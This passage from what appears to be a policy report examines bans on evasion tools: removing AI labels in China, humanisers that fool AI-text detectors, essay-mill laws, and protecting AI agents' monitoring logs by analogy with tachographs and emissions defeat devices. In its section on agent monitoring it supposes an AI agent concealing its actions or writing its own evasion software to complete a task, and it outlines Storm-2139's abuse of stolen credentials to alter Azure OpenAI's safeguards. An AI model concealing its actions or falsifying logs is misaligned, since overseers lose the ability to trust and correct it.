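The comparison shows that officials can deal with only a tiny share of what people post, so they have to rely on platforms and deterrence. It does not show what share of unlabelled AI content they catch, because many of the 7.8 billion videos were presumably made without AI or properly labelled, and the 960,000 items included other violations and may not all have been videos. The 960,000 figure also probably comes from the April to June 2025 campaign, before the supply ban took effect.

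It also leaves out what platforms remove on their own initiative. Rednote, a social media app that receives over 9 million posts a day, handled more than a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026. Over 800,000 of these were accounts run by AI, which Rednote considers a threat to its appeal as a place to meet people. Even so, Qian still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote and WeChat in early June. Qian's search was informal, but it is more direct evidence of poor compliance than the comparison with total uploads.

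### The official case for success

Yu presents the labelling system as a success. In its first four months, major AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content and gave users over a billion labelled files. Social platforms added notices to more than 220 million posts and other items. In a survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. Yu concludes that false information now has less room to spread.

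These figures are good evidence that large companies label their output, which is an achievement in so short a time. They are much weaker evidence about removal, because nobody counted how many labels people removed. The gap between a billion labelled files and 220 million notices doesn't measure removal, since users may never post many of the files they make. The secretariat of the committee responsible for the technical guidance ran the survey, which covered what people noticed and believed, not whether they could spot a fake.

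*China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives a more concrete example. Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video of a luxury car in August 2025, and "old friends" phoned to ask for loans. Wang told Xinhua that nobody would have believed the video a month later, because it would have needed a label. A label probably would have helped, since Wang does not seem to have been trying to defraud anyone, but a swindler could have bought a tool to remove it for less than the price of a coffee.

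In the same article, Yu promised firm action against people who provide tools that undermine labelling, so the CAC evidently did not consider that problem solved.

### People wrongly flagged as using AI

Platforms' attempts to find unlabelled content cause the clearest harm to lawful activity. Qian reports that many Rednote and Weibo users complain of having their own writing flagged as AI-generated. Digital artists have also been flagged, and some now livestream their drawing to prove that their work is human-made. False accusations also lead people to look for ways to avoid being flagged, which is why some honest students pay for humanisers. Stricter detection could therefore increase demand for the tools that Article 10 bans.

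Courts have begun to limit how platforms act against suspected unlabelled AI text. *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章* (费, 2026) describes the case of Tang, a user whose post a platform hid because its algorithm had classified it as unlabelled AI text. The platform also barred Tang from posting. It argued that its detection method was a trade secret and that it owed no explanation. The Beijing Internet Court held that the platform, which controls the algorithm, must give a reasonable explanation, and that people cannot be expected to keep drafts of what they write on the spot. It ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of a violation.

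The court published the case in November 2026 along with figures on all disputes over platforms' penalties. It received 311 such cases in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026. Most of that growth may be unrelated to AI, because the figures also cover online shopping and livestreaming.

Article 10 could deter researchers, although the documented complaints come from writers and artists. The article has no exemption for research, so a scientist who shares a removal tool to test a watermark has to trust that officials won't consider this malicious.

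### How much depends on China's control of platforms?

The CAC has powers over online companies that most Western regulators lack. AI services for the public must register before they launch, and app stores must check how an app labels its output before accepting it. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a special labelling review to its app store. By September, the Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo stores had tightened their standards and were rechecking apps they already offered. The CAC can also summon a company's managers and order changes, as it did with ByteDance. After the Cox decision, American officials would probably need a specific statute to make app stores check labelling.

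The scale of labelling and the millions of deletions probably depend on these powers. But these powers have not kept removal tools off Chinese marketplaces, even though the CAC can easily reach those marketplaces. A similar ban would probably achieve less in a country with less control over platforms, unless that country put more effort into removal tools than the CAC seems to have done.

China's control also stops at its borders. GitHub is an American site, and Chinese users can reach foreign AI services through VPNs, which disguise where an internet connection comes from. One such service is Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator for overseas customers, which adds no visible mark by default.

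Taking openly advertised label-removal tools off shopping sites would require much less control. The newspaper's reporters found dozens of them by searching for obvious phrases, and a marketplace could run the same searches every day. Sellers would probably change their descriptions, as some already have, but customers would then find it harder to locate the products.

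## Should humanisers be banned, as essay mills were?

England and Australia have banned essay mills. Essay-mill customers, like many buyers of humanisers, hand in work they did not write. Australia has blocked hundreds of essay-mill websites, but it took more than five years to win its first penalty against a supplier, and English prosecutors had brought no cases by 2024. Humanisers would be even harder to ban, because any chatbot can rephrase an essay and some of their customers are honest students who fear a false accusation. Limits on advertising and changes in how universities assess students look more promising.

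### How a detector judges an essay

Without a watermark key, a detector can only judge how a text is written. Many detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how hard it is to predict each word from the words before it. A language model gives the first word a probability p₁, the second p₂, and so on. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If every word had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10, and at 1 in 50 it would be 50. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their prose usually has low perplexity. It also tends to be evenly predictable, while people mix routine sentences with surprising ones. Researchers call this variation burstiness.

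Another method compares how probable a text is under a chatbot and under the raw language model the chatbot was trained from. A text that is much more probable under the chatbot is likely to be AI-written. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), a study of humanisers, cites evidence that this works better than Binoculars, an earlier detector. Asking ChatGPT whether a passage is AI-written works badly because it misses much of the AI text. Many commercial detectors are classifiers trained on large numbers of human and AI texts.

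All these methods use style to estimate the probability that a chatbot wrote a text. They can therefore wrongly flag a person who writes plain, predictable prose, and miss a chatbot's essay once its style changes.

### What humanisers change, and who sells them

According to Tech & Learning, humanisers look for phrases typical of AI and suggest less common ones, and may add contractions to make the text more casual. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) explains that they target surface measures such as perplexity and burstiness.

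Humanisers often damage the content they rewrite. *Humanized but Still True?* checked 363 texts that commercial humanisers produced for a comparison in October 2026. Every tool changed quotations, numbers or names in a large share of the documents, most often by rewording a quotation. On numbers and names alone, 10 of the 11 tools exceeded the paper's 20% threshold. These errors could help a teacher, who can ask a student to explain a quotation that doesn't match its source, whatever a detector reports. But honest students who use a humaniser for protection from a detector may also end up misquoting a source.

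The market for humanisers is crowded. *Triospect* (2026), which describes a new detector, lists 16 commercial humanisers, and monthly leaderboards test 11 to 14 of them against five to seven commercial detectors. One seller, Undetectable AI, claimed more than 22 million users in March 2026, though that figure may include people who only use its detector. The company refunds the cost of humanising if a detector flags the result.

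Some sellers advertise evasion openly. *Is Pangram AI Detector Accurate?* (Gherman, 2026), on StealthGPT's website, questions a rival product's accuracy and promotes the company's own tools. StealthGPT promises there that its autotyper will beat the detectors GPTZero and Turnitin "effortlessly", and that its rewriting strips the watermarks of Claude and Google's Gemini. Others, such as Scribbr, are less blunt. Scribbr sells proofreading and plagiarism checks to students, and offers an AI detector and a humaniser side by side. On its *AI Humanizer* page, it promises to remove "telltale signs" of AI and make writing sound authentic.

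### Detection before and after humanising

In the August 2025 test by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram held up against humanisers such as StealthGPT. On ordinary text, its false-positive and false-negative rates were both close to zero, and it stayed largely accurate on passages of under 50 words. The commercial detectors did better than the one open-source detector.

A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reported a far worse result. Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of AI rewrites that had been run through version 11 of Undetectable AI. Pangram also flagged 14.9% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The researchers consider this inconsistent with advertised false-positive rates below 1%. But ChatGPT was already available by then, so some of the flagged abstracts may have been partly AI-written. The miss rates don't have this weakness,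 because the researchers knew that AI had produced the humanised text.

The two studies' results are compatible because they used different humanisers and different texts. A detector's success against StealthGPT in 2025 was a poor guide to its success against Undetectable AI in 2026.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) examines whether conferences can let reviewers polish their own writing with AI but not generate it, and concludes that organisers cannot currently enforce such a rule. Measuring false positives properly requires text that is certainly human, so the researchers used reviews that scientists wrote for NeurIPS, an AI conference, between 2013 and 2015, years before ChatGPT. They set the thresholds of open-source detectors on some of these reviews, then tested detectors on 50,156 reviews, 2,000 of which had been through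 Undetectable AI. Universities that allow AI for grammar but not for drafting also have to distinguish polished text from generated text.

Detector makers have tried to catch humanisers by studying their output. Turnitin updated its detector for this in August 2025, and *Triospect* used three commercial humanisers to build a collection of texts for testing detectors. Humaniser sellers have also kept releasing new versions, and they can quickly learn from the monthly leaderboards which detectors still catch their products. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at the company that makes Grammarly, told the New York Times that this race is "ultimately, a dead end", according to The Star. Her company sells tools to both sides, but the 2026 results support her view. They don't show how long each side's lead lasts, which would require testing the same two products before and after an update.

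### How evasion weakens every accusation

Suppose 10,000 students each hand in an essay, and AI wrote 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones will flag 800 AI essays and 90 human ones, so about 10% of the flagged essays are human-written. If humanisers cut the detection rate to 20%, the detector flags only 200 AI essays but still flags 90 human ones, and the human-written share of flagged essays rises to about 31%.

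| Detection rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Innocent share of all flagged essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 20% | 200 | 90 | 31% |
| 4% | 40 | 90 | 69% |

The last row shows what would happen if everyone who used AI also used a humaniser about as good as Undetectable AI was in the 2026 test. The middle row shows a less extreme case, in which detection falls from 80% to 20%. This would happen if three quarters of the cheats used a humaniser that always worked and the others used none.

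Every row has 90 wrongly flagged students, so humanisers don't cause more false accusations in this example, but they do make each flag weaker evidence, even against a student who has never used one. A university could respond with a stricter threshold. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% and detection still at 20%, 45 of the 245 flagged essays, or 18%, would be by innocent students. In practice, a stricter threshold usually lets more AI essays through.

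### Who is wrongly flagged?

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of them AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Writers with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose predictable words, which lowers the perplexity of their text. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors wrongly flagged far fewer of them.

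Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* describes Ken Sahib, a multilingual student in New York who had spent most of his childhood in Italy. He received a zero on an assignment to summarise a reading and called the experience "overwhelming".

The detectors of 2023 are out of date, and Jabarian and Imas's results suggest that the best commercial products now make far fewer mistakes. But a detector that wrongly flags few essays overall can still wrongly flag a much larger share of one group's essays. In the example above, suppose that non-native speakers wrote 900 of the 9,000 human essays and that the detector wrongly flagged 6% of those, or 54 students. The overall rate would still be 1% if the detector flagged only 36 of the other 8,100 essays.

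A humaniser gives a student in that position some protection against the detector. Banning humanisers would remove that protection without making the detector more accurate. A university could reduce the demand for such protection by refusing to punish anyone on a detector's score alone, as Turnitin itself advises.

Regulators can also act against companies selling detectors that don't work. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed a complaint against Workado, which had advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The FTC also alleged that Workado had trained the detector to classify only academic text, although the company claimed to have used blog posts and Wikipedia entries too.

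The FTC's final order against Workado dates from August 28, 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). It bars Workado from making claims about a detector's effectiveness without "competent and reliable evidence", and the FTC required the company to email its customers about the settlement. CyberScoop reported that Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing. The order covers one company and sets no minimum accuracy, so an inaccurate detector can stay on sale if its advertising is honest.

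The FTC could use the same power against sellers whose humanisers fail to beat the detectors they claim to beat. That would protect customers from false claims, but it wouldn't stop the sale of humanisers that work. A seller whose product got past Pangram 96% of the time would have enough evidence to support its claim.

### What the essay-mill bans achieved

England's *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* makes it a crime for a business to complete all or part of an assignment that a student has to do personally, or to advertise such a service. The penalty is a fine, and students commit no offence merely by using the service. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the business intended to help anyone cheat. The business has a defence if it proves that it did not know, and could not with reasonable diligence have known, that the student might use the material in the assignment. A standard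 contract term forbidding such use is not enough on its own. Legislators had good reason to add this rule, since a 2017 study found such disclaimers on all 26 essay-mill websites it examined.

The law's supporters hoped to change students' attitudes and expected few convictions. Tom Yates, of the Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education, told academics not to expect many, according to Times Higher Education's *Judge contract cheating law 'on culture change, not prosecutions'* (2022). *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*, a 2024 legal study, found that prosecutors in England and Wales had taken no action under the Act. It attributes this partly to the lack of a dedicated regulator to investigate. New Zealand's older ban seems to have led to only one case, in 2014.

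Australia's law, which took effect in September 2020, has stronger penalties and a regulator funded to enforce it, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA). TEQSA's *Prohibiting commercial academic cheating services bill fact sheet* (2022) lists up to two years in prison and a fine of A$110,000 for commercial suppliers. Unpaid helpers face only civil penalties. Phillip Dawson, an assessment researcher at Deakin University, had objected that the draft law was too broad. Campus Morning Mail's *Beating contract cheating big sticks aren't everything* reports his warning that it could let TEQSA pursue friends and family, whose help might be wrong but "should not be a crime".

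Because many sellers are abroad and hard to prosecute, TEQSA has focused on blocking their websites. In 2022 it agreed a procedure with internet providers for blocking sites without going to court each time. According to TEQSA, the first 40 sites blocked had been receiving about 450,000 visits a month from Australia. TEQSA's *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity* reports that the total had reached 475 by May 2025. The Australian Computer Society's *Australians blocked from cheating sites* mentions a TEQSA database of more than 2,333 suspected sites, 579 of which specifically targeted students in Australia. Blocking on this scale probably inconveniences sellers, but they can move their sites to new addresses.

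The first penalties came in March 2026, when a Federal Court of Australia judge ordered Chegg, an American study-help company, to pay A$500,000 and a further A$150,000 towards costs. *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc* (Lenehan, 2026) describes how three Monash University students got answers to assessed work from the company. One student copied the answers, including their errors. Chegg had an honour code and told its experts not to answer exam questions, but it admitted that these precautions had failed. The last of the three incidents had happened almost four years before the judgment, whereas a humaniser can change every few months.

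Chegg's Australian subscribers fell from 117,216 in 2022 to 33,140 by early 2026, a drop of 72%. The ban probably explains little of this, because the company's worldwide subscribers fell by 65% between 2022 and 2025.

### Did the bans reduce cheating or change its form?

TEQSA has seen a substantial fall in traffic to cheating websites. It has also received more reports of sellers approaching students directly, by email or in class chat groups, and of sellers blackmailing customers. TEQSA thinks its enforcement and the spread of AI may both be responsible.

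University records support the idea that AI is replacing essay mills. At the University of New South Wales, proven cases of contract cheating, in which a student gets someone else to do the work, fell from 232 in 2023 to 132 in 2024, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Did AI Kill the Contract Cheater?* (2026). Over the same period, cases of AI misuse there rose from 166 to 530 (UNSW, 2025).

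At Deakin University, by contrast, contract cheating cases rose from 969 to 1,179 in the same year, according to its *Student Academic Integrity 2024 Annual Report*. But 427 of the 1,179 cases involved AI, which UNSW counts separately, and Deakin attributes the increase to software that searches for cheating on a large scale. Neither university's records include cheating that staff missed. The bans may well have driven some customers away from essay mills, but many of those customers could now get a free essay from a chatbot.

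### Would these laws cover a humaniser?

The English Act might already cover some humanisers. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* notes that the Act does not expressly mention tools for fooling detectors, but argues that a company that rewrites a student's text could be completing "part" of the assignment, so that nobody could reasonably consider it the student's own work. The study applies this reasoning to Quillbot, a rewriting tool, and to Phrasly, an American humaniser that advertised in Britain and published a guide called "How to Bypass Turnitin".

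Under this reading, whether a humaniser is legal depends on what the customer pastes in. A student who humanises a chatbot's essay has not done the assignment personally, while one who humanises their own essay arguably has. The seller may not know who wrote the text, but one that advertises beating detectors would find it hard to prove reasonable diligence. The same reading could cover ChatGPT, as the study warns, because the Act requires no intent to help students cheat. Prosecutors could then spare general-purpose chatbots only by choosing not to charge their providers.

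Australian law covers work that is, or could reasonably be regarded as, a substantial part of an assessment task that students must undertake personally. In the Chegg case, Lenehan interpreted "work" as the intellectual labour a person performs, rather than the finished answer. Chegg's experts had plainly done such labour. A humaniser's seller could argue that its software only rewords an essay, and that the student or a chatbot did the thinking. TEQSA could reply that putting ideas into words is a large part of writing an essay. The judge had no reason to decide this question, because people had written all of Chegg's answers.

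Autotypers fall further outside both laws because they only type a finished text and contribute no ideas or words to the assignment. To ban these evasion tools, a legislature would need a new law with its own primary-purpose test.

### A supply ban, advertising limits or different assignments

A supply ban could take products like StealthGPT out of app stores and cut off the subscriptions that pay for new versions. As with watermark removers, though, anyone could still ask a chatbot for a paraphrase. *Humanized but Still True?* also tested a downloadable humaniser with 12 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer when compressed. Blocking websites would not affect copies people already have.

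A ban could also affect lawful editing. *Deterring academic cheating services*, from IPEd, a professional body for editors, reports that when Australia was drafting its essay-mill law, stakeholders worried it would cover legitimate help such as editing. Humanisers are closer to ordinary editing than essay mills are, so the worry is more serious for a ban on humanisers. A company like Scribbr might drop useful writing aids rather than risk a dispute over their purpose.

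Limits on advertising would do less harm than a ban, because they would leave the software available to people who want it for protection. Officials can also find advertisements far more easily than they can prove how a customer used a program. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* found many in large online platforms' public advertising archives. TEQSA's *Cheating websites blocked* counts 841 social media accounts that the regulator had worked to disrupt, along with almost 290 websites. Bad publicity can be enough to make a company act. The Star reports that Perplexity said it had cut ties with an advertising agency after the New York Times asked about videos in which a woman used the company's browser to do a school report.

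An advertising rule would work best if it covered paid influencers and applied only to promises to disguise work submitted for assessment. It would have to respect free-speech law, and sellers would soon promise "natural" writing instead. Students would still hear about humanisers from friends. But the TikTok videos reach people who have never searched for a way to cheat, and only about 9% of American students in one large study admitted to outright cheating. Keeping that share from growing may be a more realistic aim than taking humanisers away from students who already use them.

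Changing assessment goes further, because it reduces the need for detectors. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that the real problem is what schools choose to measure. The University of Sydney pioneered a "two-lane" approach, which allows AI in some assessments and restricts it in others. In practice, the restricted assessments have to be supervised, for example in an exam room or an interview, because enforcing the restriction would otherwise depend on detectors again. Kane Murdoch, who handles misconduct at Macquarie University, told The Sydney Morning Herald that there will be more cheating than ever at universities that have changed only how their assessments look.

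Supervised assessment takes staff time and is awkward for students who study remotely, and a two-hour exam cannot test whether someone can research and revise a long essay. A university could keep the long essay and ask each student to discuss it with a teacher for ten minutes. A humaniser could not help a student who didn't understand what they had handed in. For the 10,000 essays in the example, these discussions would take about 1,667 hours.

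Organisations outside education often have no equivalent of an exam. A scientific conference can't make its reviewers write in a supervised room, and a shopping site can't interview everyone who reviews a product. A reviewer's employer or a shop's payment records may confirm that a real person is involved, but not whether that person wrote the review.

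## Could a ban protect the monitoring of AI agents?

A ban on tools for defeating agent monitoring would probably achieve less than a duty on businesses to keep their own agents' monitoring intact. Few cases involving such tools have reached the courts, so the best evidence comes from bans on tampering with equipment that businesses have to keep on their vehicles. The EU bans devices that manipulate the driving-time recorders in lorries, and the United States bans devices that disable emissions controls. Officials can enforce these bans because they can stop and search vehicles and because hauliers and carmakers need official approval to operate. Officials have far less access to an AI agent running on a rented server.

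### What monitoring consists of and who wants to defeat it

Agent monitoring starts with identification, which lets other people see that a program is an agent and whose it is. For example, a program that requests a web page normally sends a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the program. A log records the agent's instructions and actions, such as the pages it opened and the payments it made. A reviewer, who may be a person or another program, reads the log or approves actions before the agent takes them. A reviewer who relies on a falsified log will miss anything it omits.

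A business might want to defeat the monitoring of its own agent, for instance if the log shows that the agent unlawfully turned down loan applicants. A user might want to hide an agent from an employer who has forbidden it or from a shop that blocks agents. An outsider who has taken over someone else's agent might want to erase the evidence. A ban on supplying evasion tools could make it harder for all of them to buy one.

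The agent itself might also conceal its actions if that helped it complete its task. A supply ban would not deter it, because fines give an agent no reason to comply and it may be able to write its own software.

### Tachographs and the devices that falsify them

Lorry drivers in the EU may normally drive for no more than nine hours a day. A tachograph records when the lorry moves and identifies the driver from a personal card that the driver inserts. A false record lets a haulier make more deliveries with the same driver, so the haulier and the driver may both want one.

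Article 32 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* forbids falsifying, concealing or destroying tachograph data. It also forbids carrying a device that could do this on the vehicle, so police don't have to prove the driver used it. Member states must ban the production, distribution, advertising and sale of devices "constructed and/or intended" for manipulating tachographs. This test is stricter than a primary-purpose test, because a device built for manipulation is illegal even if it has another use.

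ROADPOL, a network of European traffic police forces, runs regular weeks of roadside checks. The table combines figures from ROADPOL (2021) and trans.info's *Roadpol* (2022).

| Week of checks | Lorries checked | Manipulated tachographs | Manipulations per 1,000 lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 206,304 | 321 | 1.6 |
| February 2021 | 240,924 | 796 | 3.3 |
| February 2022 | 210,365 | 537 | 2.6 |

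The rate of manipulation doubled between the first two checks and then fell by almost a quarter, although ROADPOL officials said in 2021, 2022 and 2024 that manipulation was getting worse every year. In February 2024, officers checked 248,498 lorries and found deliberate manipulation only "in isolated cases" (ROADPOL, 2024).

These low rates could mean that the ban deters most hauliers or that officers miss most devices. Some devices are hard to find. During joint inspections in November 2025, it took technical experts to uncover a complex one in Germany, according to the European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections*. The authorities kept the vehicle off the road until it was repaired and they had received a €30,000 deposit towards the expected fine.

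Drivers misuse tachographs much more often than they manipulate them. In the February 2022 checks, officers found 5,520 tachographs that drivers had not managed properly, about ten times the number of manipulations. In one week of May 2026, police in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt checked 436 vehicles and recorded 71 cases of incorrect use, according to the Ministerium für Inneres und Sport Sachsen-Anhalt's *Fast 40 Prozent der Fahrzeuge mit Beanstandungen* (2026).

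Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026) reports that, in a November 2026 case, Danish police fined a driver 108,000 kroner because the lorry had an illegal tachograph and the driver had made 16 trips without inserting a card. A supply ban could have stopped the sale of the tachograph, but not the trips without a card, because those required no illegal device. Similarly, a business can neglect to monitor an agent without using an evasion tool.

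In 2021 and 2022, inspectors found 3.81 offences per 100 working days checked at hauliers' offices and 2.11 at the roadside, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Part of the gap may be because officials choose which companies to visit. Offences involving recording equipment rose from 9% to 12% of the total, although this category includes faulty equipment as well as manipulation. Over the same period, the number of units officers had for analysing tachograph records fell by 36%.

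Newer tachographs partly make up for this by sending a few pieces of data to a roadside reader while the lorry is moving. Officers use the data to decide which lorries to stop. The regulation does not allow automatic fines based on it, so an honest driver flagged by mistake is delayed but not fined.

### When the recorder's supplier is the problem

American truckers must use a similar recorder, the electronic logging device (ELD), but manufacturers certify their own products. *Medical Cards, English Proficiency Reshape Roadcheck Violations* (Lockridge, 2026) reports growing complaints about falsified logs and unscrupulous ELD providers. The federal trucking regulator tightened its registration process in late 2025 but did not require third-party certification.

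In November 2026 the regulator removed 133 devices from its register, the most it had ever removed at once, according to Garner-Bunch's *Cracking down on fraud* (2026). FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) puts the number at 121. The trucking industry's main association has called for independent certification.

Companies that sell monitoring for AI agents could have a conflict of interest, because a business that wants its logs to show no problems may prefer a supplier that lets it edit entries. A ban on evasion tools might not cover a product sold as a logging system. An independent certifier could test whether customers can change entries without leaving a record of the change.

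Since April 2026, American inspectors have ordered drivers with tampered logs to stop driving, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA’s annual Roadcheck blitz* (2026). FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) reports that inspectors checked 53,271 drivers in a three-day operation that May and issued 146 such orders for tampering. That is 2.7 per 1,000 drivers, close to the European rates. The organisers had announced the dates and the focus on tampering in advance, so some offenders may have avoided driving on those days.

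### Volkswagen and the trade in defeat devices

The US Clean Air Act forbids disabling a vehicle's emissions controls. It also forbids making, selling or installing a part if "a principal effect" of the part is to bypass or disable those controls and the supplier knows, or should know, that buyers will use it that way. A part can have several principal effects, so a device that also makes the engine more powerful can still be illegal.

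Volkswagen's defeat device was software built into its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen gave unconvincing explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the United States.

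The researchers caught Volkswagen by collecting their own data under conditions the software did not recognise as a test. An inspector of AI agents could similarly compare a company's log with records the company doesn't control, such as those kept by its bank or by the websites the agent visited.

Truck owners can also buy defeat devices and fit them later. According to DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026), common examples are electronic tuners that reprogram a vehicle's software and kits for removing its exhaust filter. Owners may want more power or lower fuel and repair costs. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, or 15% of those fitted with them. It compared the extra pollution over the trucks' lifetimes to putting nine million more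 pickups with working controls on the road. The estimate relied on evidence from investigations of suppliers, so it probably missed some of the trade.

The Independent's *DOJ ends its crackdown on drivers who remove diesel emissions controls* (2026) uses the same figure of nine million trucks to describe the effect of a recent change in enforcement. But the EPA's estimate covered trucks that owners had already altered, so it cannot show how many more owners will alter theirs.

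From 2020 to 2023, the EPA made enforcement against suppliers of defeat devices a national priority. It concluded 172 civil cases with $55.5 million in penalties, an average of about $323,000 per case. Online marketplaces were harder to penalize. In 2023 the government sued eBay over the sale of more than 343,000 defeat devices on its site. A judge dismissed the case the next year, ruling that eBay was not the seller and that a federal law protected it from liability for its users' listings.

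### How criminal enforcement ended

For some years, federal prosecutors also brought criminal cases. Heavy Duty Trucking reports prison sentences for shop owners and fines of up to seven figures for businesses. Some penalties were small compared with the profits. The Autopian describes an Indiana man who earned $4.3 million from tampering with hundreds of vehicles and received four months in prison and a $25,000 fine, less than 1% of what he earned. It also describes Troy Lake, a Colorado mechanic who went to prison after admitting that he disabled the diagnostic systems of at least 344 heavy trucks. President Trump pardoned him in November 2025.

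In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with onboard diagnostic systems, the computers that monitor a vehicle's emissions controls. It also planned to drop pending prosecutions, according to Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting*. Civil penalties remain possible. In March a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts, a company convicted in one of these cases, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. The government did not oppose the request, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented the company.

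The department said its decision would avoid "overcriminalization" and use its resources efficiently. CBS News reports that a legal argument also played a part. The Act's ban on selling defeat devices carries only civil penalties, so prosecutors had charged people with a separate crime, tampering with a monitoring device that the Act requires someone to maintain. Tracy Coiteux, a workshop owner appealing a conviction, argued that the Act does not require anyone to maintain the onboard system once the vehicle is in use. If that argument is right, Congress banned the sale of the evasion tool but did not make it a crime to interfere with the monitor.

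A law against tampering with AI agents' logs could have the same gap if no rule required anyone to keep them. The prosecutions ended even though Congress had not changed the Act, which also shows how much a supply ban depends on officials' priorities. It is too early to tell whether sales of defeat devices have risen as a result.

### Why inspection and licences matter

A lorry has a number plate, an identifiable owner and a sealed tachograph, and it has to use public roads. Under the EU regulation, an authority must approve each type of tachograph before it goes on sale. Approved workshops inspect each tachograph at least every two years and check that no manipulation device is attached. A haulier also needs an operator's licence. Having a manipulation device on a vehicle is among the most serious offences in EU transport law, and the company can lose its licence for it. For a large haulier,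 that could be much worse than a fine.

The ban on aftermarket defeat devices operates without some of these controls. Many American states do not test diesel pickups' emissions, so an altered truck may never reach an inspector. Carmakers need the EPA's approval for every model, but a shop does not need approval before it sells tuning software.

AI agents are even harder to inspect, because a business can run one from another country and delete it within seconds, and a customer may not know that it exists. However, banks, hospitals and insurers are already licensed, and their regulators can demand records. These regulators could check agents' logs during existing inspections. An online shop's agent would not be covered unless a legislature created a new inspection system.

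### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a built-in activity recorder for AI, like the tachograph in a truck. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. A system's provider and the businesses that use it, called deployers, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Breaking these duties carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's duties to mark AI-generated content.

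These duties depend on what a system is for, so they do not cover every agent. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, while one that books flights would not. The duties are also not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them by a year, to August 2, 2028.

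Unlike the tachograph regulation, the Act does not ban the supply of tampering tools. A deployer that destroyed its logs after a month would break the law, but a company that sold it software for rewriting those logs would not violate the logging rules. The Act also does not explicitly require logs to resist alteration, so whether they do will depend largely on the accompanying technical standards.

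### Computer-misuse law and Storm-2139

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer without authorisation and intentionally damaging data on it. An outsider who broke into a company's system and erased an agent's log would probably violate it. The company could alter its own log without hacking anything, although section 1519 would apply if it meant to obstruct a federal investigation. Hacking-tool offences such as Britain's section 3A are similarly limited to tools for breaking into other people's computers.

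Microsoft used hacking law against a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members used customers' login credentials that had leaked online to enter its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that they altered the services and resold access, with instructions for making content such as sexual images of celebrities. Some members created the tools, others supplied them, and buyers made the images.

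The case concerns safety filters more than agent monitoring, but stolen credentials also undermine monitoring, because the service records the activity under the wrong customer's name. Microsoft sued in Virginia in December 2024. By January 2025 a judge had authorised the company to seize a website central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* names four defendants, whom the company located in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft also announced that it was preparing to refer members of the network to criminal investigators.

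The seizure was provisional, so it did not decide whether the defendants had broken the law. But it let Microsoft disrupt a supplier without first finding the people behind it, which the FCC could not do with C.T.S., the Chinese jammer seller. Microsoft didn't need a special ban on evasion tools because the group relied on stolen credentials. A tool that customers use with their own accounts is much harder to challenge under hacking law.

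### Amazon's case against Perplexity

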